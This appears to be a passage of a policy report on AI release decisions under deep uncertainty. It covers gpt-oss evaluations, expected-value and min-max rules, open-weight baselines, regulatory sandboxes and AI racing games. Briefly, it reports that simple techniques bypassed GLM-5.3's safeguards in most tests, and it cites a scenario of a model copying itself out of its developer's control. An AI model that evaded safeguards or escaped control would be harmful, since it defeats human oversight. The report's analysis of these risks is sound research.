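OpenAI asked a small group of outside experts to review its method. One was METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, which published an account of its review in October 2025. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out in 14 business days, which ruled out slow work such as a long laboratory trial. It did not assess whether releasing the weights was a good idea. Its nondisclosure agreement gave OpenAI approval over the published account. METR says it removed one reference to an earlier draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

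METR made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counts nine as adopted, and METR counts eight as fully adopted. OpenAI corrected a biology test that had been overestimating performance and reran all the models on it. It also specified what resources it assumed a misuser would have. In response to the reviewers as a group, it added a test based on laboratory procedures that are not available online.

The recommendation that METR considered only partly addressed was to publish clear criteria for the "High" level. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not share them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers therefore can't tell whether the models passed, because the result depends on the threshold. On one multiple-choice test of laboratory know-how, for example, every model scored above the 80th percentile of individual experts (63 percent), but none scored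 above the experts' combined answers (80 percent).

The margin also depended on very few tests. METR notes that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, leaving only ProtocolQA, which asks models to find errors in laboratory procedures. Reviewers recommended dropping ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because removing it would have left a major gap. Keeping it was the cautious choice for measuring skill, but it made it harder for a model to count as "High" if the model had to beat every baseline.

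METR also points out that the study left out people with more resources than the assumed misuser. A state that can build its own models has little need for gpt-oss, but a biology start-up might retrain the model at great expense for legitimate reasons and publish the result, which a misuser with little money could then build on. A single misuser's budget is therefore a poor measure of how much effort might eventually go into an open model.

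### An expected-value view of the same release

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, judged the release by its expected consequences. He thought it would reduce deaths over the longer term but would also cause perhaps 2,000 deaths in expectation through bioterrorism. He tentatively supported the release, though he was reluctant to endorse it because of those deaths.

A 1 in 1,000 chance of an attack that kills 2 million people amounts to 2,000 expected deaths. A company that uses a feasibility test never has to state this number, because the test counts harm below the threshold as acceptable. Greenblatt's estimate makes the expected deaths explicit, so supporters of the release have to say what makes up for them.

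He mentions that open models help safety researchers, including those at Redwood. Suppose, for illustration, that this research slightly lowers the probability of an AI catastrophe that would kill all 8 billion people. A reduction of 1 in 4 million would save 2,000 lives in expectation, exactly offsetting the deaths expected from the release. A reduction of 1 in a million would save 8,000, and one of 1 in 10 million only 800. Nobody can measure effects this small, so two analysts who agree about bioterrorism could still disagree about whether the release saves lives. Min-max on deaths would not settle the disagreement, because if an AI catastrophe is possible whether or not OpenAI publishes the weights, both options have the same worst case.

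Although gpt-oss passed, Greenblatt thought there was about a 25 percent chance that it would in retrospect fit OpenAI's "High" level in biology, and a 35 percent chance for o3. That much doubt would count against gpt-oss by the standard Anthropic applied to Claude Opus 4. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI could not have added filters that misusers couldn't remove.

A commenter with laboratory experience answered that creating a biological weapon takes manual skills that written tests don't measure. That could make the real danger smaller than the scores suggest, though the commenter concluded that nobody yet knows how large the danger is.

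### When "no worse than what exists" moves the baseline

OpenAI put more emphasis on comparisons with existing models than it had in earlier releases, because it could do so little after publishing the weights. Such comparisons are a sensible way to estimate the effect of a single release decision. If someone who wants to misuse a model can already download an equally capable one, withholding a second prevents little harm.

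It works badly as a limit on total risk. Let G₀ be the loss from open models today and Gᵢ the loss after the i-th new release. If each release may add at most ε, then after n releases

Gₙ − G₀ = (G₁ − G₀) + … + (Gₙ − Gₙ₋₁) ≤ nε

If the loss starts at 2 and each release adds 1, the seventh release brings it to 9. This exceeds the limit for a society with a critical loss of 8, even though each of the seven developers can truthfully say it added only 1. Wallace and colleagues warn of this problem and recommend considering absolute risk as well, since a series of small steps could take open models to "High" or "Critical" capability.

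The baseline changed while OpenAI was running its tests. At first the company mainly compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1. Then two other Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the state of the art in biology. Compared with only the earlier models, gpt-oss would have looked like a bigger advance. Greenblatt accepted that gpt-oss was not much better than other open models, but thought the overall level of risk mattered more if developers wanted to avoid a race to the bottom.

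Developers could fix the baseline at a particular date, so that each comparison would include all the small increases since then. They would still need an absolute limit to decide when to stop.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

In August 2025, none of the models OpenAI tested could break into any of its five simulated networks without help. Thirteen months later, OpenAI rated its own Astra model "Critical" in cybersecurity. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), MIT Technology Review reported in October that open models trailed closed ones by only a few months. The margin that gpt-oss had in cybersecurity matters less now because someone intent on misuse would start with a better model.

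One candidate is GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which delayed publishing the weights for safety reasons. ChinaTechNews' *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a Concordia AI researcher who believed this was the first time a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for such a delay. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to refuse malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring protect a hosted service, but someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out.

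Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3 in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time in simulated tests. They acknowledge that the model can also help defenders, and cite an assessment by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that ranked it the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that had restricted access to its own Claude Mythos Preview because of similar cyber abilities.

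On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy whose rules include the moving baseline. The policy assigns each new model to one of three tiers in each of four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.

| Tier | Capability in the area | Condition for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard procedures |
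| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below leading closed models | Analysis against "red lines", mitigations, tests without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to leading closed models | A documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

L3 resembles a robust feasibility test, but L1 is a comparison with what already exists. If GLM-5.3 is still the strongest open model in cybersecurity, DeepSeek can treat any slightly weaker model as L1 in that area. The same model, though no more dangerous then, might have been L2 or L3 before Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights.

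The policy has some protection against this. DeepSeek tests every model without guardrails before publishing its weights, and says it won't proceed if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It also records each model's marginal and cumulative contributions to risk, according to 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. But ChinaTechNews reports that the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and hasn't promised to publish its full safety-margin analyses. An outsider therefore can't tell how large the cumulative contribution would have to be before DeepSeek held back a model in the lowest tier.

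## How do the rules work when release is gradual and rivals respond?

A developer usually makes a series of decisions about a model. It can release the model to a few people first, watch what happens, and then expand or withdraw the release. It can also train in stages and test the model between them. Meanwhile, rival companies react to what it does.

### A reversible first step

In the second version of the developer's example, broad release loses 8u − 6, limited release loses 2u + 3 and no release loses 6.5, where u is actual misuse divided by estimated misuse. With h0 = 1 and Gc = 5.5, the developer holds the model back under min-max and releases it to everyone under robust satisficing.

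Now suppose the developer can first run a one-month pilot with a few thousand users. The pilot adds 0.4u to the loss whatever the developer does next. It reveals the true value of u and how people misuse the model, which lets the developer build safeguards that reduce the loss under limited release to 1.25u + 3. After the pilot, broad release is best if u is below about 1.33, limited release with the new safeguards is best if u is between about 1.33 and 2.8, and withdrawing the model is best if u is above 2.8.

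| Plan | Largest loss, h0 = 1 | Robustness ĥ, Gc = 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad release at once | 10 | 0.44 |
| Limited release at once | 7 | 0.25 |
| No release | 6.5 | 0 |
| Pilot, then the best response | 6.3 | 0.52 |
| Pilot, then broad release regardless | 10.8 | 0.37 |

Running the pilot and then making the best response now ranks first under both rules, but only narrowly under min-max. If the pilot did 25 percent more harm, this plan's largest loss would equal that of holding back.

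Most of the pilot's benefit comes from the safeguards. If the pilot revealed u but taught the developer nothing about preventing misuse, its largest loss would be 7.3 and its robustness 0.37, so the developer would not run it under either rule. At u = 2 the developer would want to hold back anyway, and knowing u doesn't reduce the loss from doing so. A developer that minimizes its largest regret would run even this pilot, because the pilot's regret is at most 0.8, compared with up to 3.5 for broad release.

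The last row of the table shows what happens if the developer can't stop in practice, perhaps because it has promised investors a launch date or customers have come to depend on the model. It then expands the release regardless of what the pilot shows, and does worse under both rules than if it had released the model broadly at once.

The same row applies if harm appears late. If serious misusers need six months to prepare, a one-month pilot will show misuse at the expected level even when misuse will eventually reach twice that level, and the developer will expand in good faith.

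Staged training has a further limit, because a pause doesn't remove the risks from the model the company has already trained.

### Signposts, triggers and prepared responses

Planners facing deep uncertainty often decide in advance how a plan will change. They choose signposts, which are measurements that show whether an assumption still holds. For each signpost, they set a trigger, the value at which the plan changes, and prepare a response. In the pilot, the signpost is the ratio of actual misuse to forecast misuse, the trigger is 1.33, and the response is limited release with better safeguards.

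The trigger has to allow for measurement error. If u is really 1.6 but the pilot shows 1.28, the developer expands and loses 1.8 more than it would have lost by restricting access. If u is really 1.15 but the pilot shows 1.38, it restricts access unnecessarily and loses about 1.2 more. Here the developer loses less by restricting unnecessarily than by expanding wrongly, which is a reason to set the trigger somewhat below 1.33.

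In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, Lempert (2025) argues for this kind of planning in general. He argues that expert predictions can undermine trust when everyone is sure to be surprised, and recommends using several models, continuing to learn, and developing robust solutions with the public and decision makers.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) applies RDM's way of thinking to AI companies. Mengesha says their safety policies have clear internal triggers, such as capability levels, but treat each hazard separately and lack triggers for trouble that crosses from one field to another or starts outside the company. In one of his examples, a model copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself, and nobody has agreed on what should happen next.

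The company triggers are in force. The wider plans are still proposals, and Mengesha does not run any simulated futures himself.

### Free experimentation up to a hard limit

A regulator faces a harder version of the staged problem, because the firm running the experiments usually learns more than the regulator. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024, revised November 2025) look for the policy with the best guarantee. In their model, a technology is either beneficial or harmful. A firm raises the technology's level step by step, and nobody can lower it again. The firm is more willing to take risks than the regulator, perhaps because other people would bear much of the harm.

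The regulator can tax or subsidize each step, or forbid further steps, and can change the policy as it learns. It doesn't know what the firm will learn or how much the firm likes risk, so it solves a maximin problem:

choose the policy to maximize min { expected welfare : every way the firm might learn, every appetite for risk it might have }

The solution is called an adaptive sandbox. The firm pays no extra tax for going further until it reaches a hard limit, which is the level at which the regulator would stop if it ran the project itself. The regulator moves this limit as its own information changes.

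The proof has two steps. First, no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by controlling the technology directly, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. Second, the sandbox always does at least as well as direct control. If the firm reaches the limit, the result is the same. If it stops earlier, something must have alarmed it, and a more cautious regulator with the same information would have wanted to stop too.

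A tax on going further could break this guarantee by stopping the firm too soon. A subsidy would keep the guarantee, because at worst the firm would continue to the limit, where direct control would have stopped it anyway. But a subsidy could also keep the firm going after bad news. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the sandbox never does worse than a policy with such subsidies, and sometimes does better, as long as that policy doesn't switch back and forth between rewarding and penalizing progress. The sandbox therefore neither taxes nor subsidizes experimentation within the limit.

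The hard limit protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism. Suppose the next step brings society a gain of 1 if the technology is safe and a loss of 9 if it isn't, while the firm gains 1 if it is safe and loses 2 if it isn't. Society expects to benefit only if the chance of safety is above 90 percent, but the firm expects to benefit if it is above 67 percent. Both start out believing the chance is 70 percent. The firm then runs tests that would expose a harmful technology 42 percent of the time, and finds nothing. Its confidence rises to 80 percent and it goes ahead, with an expected gain of 0.4 for itself and an expected loss of 1 for society.

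A tax of 0.5 on the step would stop this firm, but not one that stood to lose only 0.5 in a disaster, because that firm's expected gain would be 0.7. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that without a hard limit, the worst case can be arbitrarily bad if potential harm outgrows potential benefit as the technology advances.

The theorem is narrower than its title suggests because the deep uncertainty is only about the firm. The regulator starts with a probability that the technology is safe, and the limit depends on that probability. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite a survey on extreme AI risks in which the 25th and 75th percentile answers differed by a factor of about 100, and regulators at those two points could set very different limits. The regulator also has to find something it can measure and cap, such as the number of users or the computing power used in training.

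Drug trials already work roughly this way, enrolling more patients in each phase if earlier results are good. Britain introduced a regulatory sandbox for financial technology in 2016, which let firms try new products under relaxed rules and within limits. But Allen (2025), in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, finds that the available evidence shows benefits for participating firms and does not show whether their innovations helped anyone else. Koh and Sanguanmoo suggest that regulators who promoted the firms they had selected were in effect subsidizing them.

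AI sandboxes have barely begun. The EU's AI Act required every member state to set one up by August 2026. The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026) reports that only one of the 27 states had a sandbox in operation in May, when a provisional deal moved the deadline back a year.

#### Averaging over what society might learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, also recommend going slowly, but they maximize expected welfare. In their model, several sectors can adopt a new technology while society gradually learns how dangerous it is. The best adoption path is gradual and convex, so it starts slowly and then speeds up. In the published version (2024), faster technical growth can make slower adoption optimal if the damage is large and rises with the technology's productivity.

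They also favor different policy instruments. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reports that they tentatively prefer a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions on its use in particular sectors.

The disagreement comes mostly from different assumptions about what the regulator can know. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that learning is public and follows a known process, so the regulator can work out in advance how much a delay is worth, whereas Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator can't. The drawback of a hard limit is that it also stops a firm that has privately found excellent evidence of safety. This is less of a problem if the regulator can inspect the evidence, because it can then raise the limit.

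### When rivals respond

Both rules treat u as fixed while the developer chooses r, but rivals react to that choice. If one company holds back, another may speed up to take its customers, or may feel safe enough to slow down too.

Limits that companies set for themselves also don't cap the total risk. If ten companies each keep their chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 percent a year, as their own limits allow, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one causes a catastrophe is 9.6 percent a year.

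In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would slow down voluntarily. By then, leaders of several American AI companies had backed slowing frontier AI development, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had urged the US government to support an international effort to make that possible. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop, while safety research advances at a fixed speed g, where full speed is 1. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

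A firm's profit grows at rate α with its own capability and shrinks at rate β with its rival's. If λ is a single rate that summarizes the danger of racing, then:

- when λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms can't sustain a safe pace
- when λ is between that figure and (1 − g)α, both racing and a safe pace are stable
- when λ is above (1 − g)α, a safe pace is stable and constant racing isn't

In one of their examples, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and λ is 0.9. Measured against their initial profits, two evenly matched firms at the safety threshold would each get 0.40 if both kept to the safe pace and 0.345 if both raced. But a firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing gets only 0.340. Each firm would therefore prefer that both slow down, but neither gains by slowing down alone if its rival will race regardless.

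Secrecy makes this worse, because a firm that can develop a model internally for months before anyone sees it can build a large lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, firms can then sustain a safe pace only if the delay before rivals see a new model is short enough.

People also seem to race for reasons other than a calculation of risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants chose repeatedly between safe development, which moved them 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps but risked losing their winnings. Raising the maximum risk of that setback from 60 to 90 percent made no significant difference to how often they chose the unsafe option. They chose it more often after their opponent had done so, and also tended to choose it more often when they were behind. These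 two findings came from exploratory analysis. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so the experiment is weak evidence about shared catastrophes.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know exactly where the safety threshold is. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how people behave when they are unsure where a threshold is. They divided 500 students in Germany into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 10 chips that cost €0.10 each and another 10 that cost €1 each, and every chip contributed paid €0.05 to everyone in the group. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, each member lost €15.

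Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range, and a computer picked the threshold at random from that range after they had contributed. Every student announced a non-binding pledge before contributing.

| Threshold | Groups (of ten) certain to avoid the loss | Students who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4, and the other six had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
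| 140 to 160 | 0 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 | 18% |

Cooperation broke down where the theory predicted. Suppose everyone else is contributing enough to reach the top of the range. A student who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95, net of the €0.05 it would have returned. If the range is 10 chips wide, withholding the chip raises the chance of losing €15 by 10 percentage points, which costs €1.50 on average, more than the student saves. If the range is 20 chips wide, the average cost is only €0.75, so the student gains by withholding. Withholding becomes profitable when the range is wider than 15/0.95, or about 15.8 chips.

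That is expected-value reasoning. A student using min-max would instead assume that the threshold was at the top of its range, however wide. If the other nine were sure to do their share, withholding even one chip would mean losing €15 in the worst case, so the student would contribute. But if the others were likely to fall too far short, the worst case would include the €15 loss whatever the student gave, so the student would contribute nothing. Min-max therefore makes cooperation less sensitive to uncertainty about the danger, but cooperation still depends entirely on trust in the other players.

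Later results are more mixed. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell put 750 people into groups of five for a ten-round game. When the threshold was about half of a group's money, every group reached it if it was certain, and 80 percent contributed that much if it was uncertain. When the threshold was three quarters of the money, the figures were 64 and 28 percent. Some groups started with the easier target and learned halfway through that the threshold was higher but less uncertain. Only 28 to 36 percent reached the higher target, so the late warning did little to help.

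These experiments suggest that better evidence about where danger begins would help AI companies cooperate, as well as help each one decide. But the experiments are games with small stakes, and they leave out the profit from getting ahead.

#### A registry of planned responses

Mengesha cites Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment in support of a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts, and drills would test them.

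Other fields have similar arrangements. The International Health Regulations, for example, require countries to report certain outbreaks within a set time, so that other countries don't have to guess. Nobody has set up a registry yet, but Mengesha thinks one could start small, with some scenarios, a few willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

Mengesha also suggests that transparency alone may be enough to improve coordination substantially, but the experiment he cites gives reason to doubt this. The students could see each other's pledges, yet 82 percent of them gave less than they had promised when the range was 100 to 200. Organizations could likewise fail to follow the plans they file. Mengesha lists plans that organizations don't intend to carry out among the ways the registry could fail, along with poorly chosen scenarios, false confidence, and capture by the companies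 or officials involved.

His proposal for bonds, which a company would forfeit if it failed to act when its own trigger was met, looks more promising. In the experiment, a student gained an average of €0.20 by withholding a chip when the range was 20 chips wide, and €0.80 when it was 100 chips wide. A penalty above those amounts would have removed the temptation. A real bond would have to exceed what a company could earn by ignoring its trigger, which might be billions of dollars.

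### Is holding back robust if others go ahead?

Suppose a developer doesn't know whether its main rival would follow if it held back. These invented figures are losses to the public:

| | Rival would follow | Rival would go ahead anyway | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 2 | 12 | 12 | 2 |
| Limited release | 8 | 10 | 10 | 6 |

Limited release does better in the second column because the developer's safer model draws users away from its rival. The developer chooses limited release if it uses min-max, but holds back if it minimizes regret. If it can accept a loss of at most 5, holding back is the only option that can meet that limit, and it does so in only one of the two cases. If it can accept a loss of 11, limited release is the only option that stays within the limit in both.

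The case for going ahead rests on the second column. Anthropic gave this reason for dropping its promise to pause. The argument is stronger for a company that is behind, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model the danger depends on the most capable system anywhere, so a follower that pauses doesn't reduce it. A leader's pause does help, but a rival that is three months behind and keeps racing will catch up in about three months.

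However, the second column may describe fewer situations than companies think. Each company can cite the others as its reason for racing, and in the middle range of Fudenberg and Koh's model they would all be better off if they all stopped racing. When the danger is high enough, a leader at the safety threshold gains from slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

Holding back may also be less of a competitive disadvantage than it appears. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that countries and firms that adopt advanced AI later but manage its risks better could overtake the first movers. If the first mover gains 100 a year and loses 40 to accidents, while a careful rival starts a year later, gains 90 and loses 10, the rival catches up four years after the first mover started. This depends on the first mover bearing most of the harm from its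 own accidents, and Jackson warns that the harm may spread to others.

The developer could improve on both rows by promising to hold back for as long as it can verify that its rival is doing the same. If the promise worked perfectly, the loss would be 2 with a rival that would follow and 10 with one that wouldn't, which matches the lower loss in each column. To keep such a promise, the developer would need to see its rival's internal models as well as the ones on sale.
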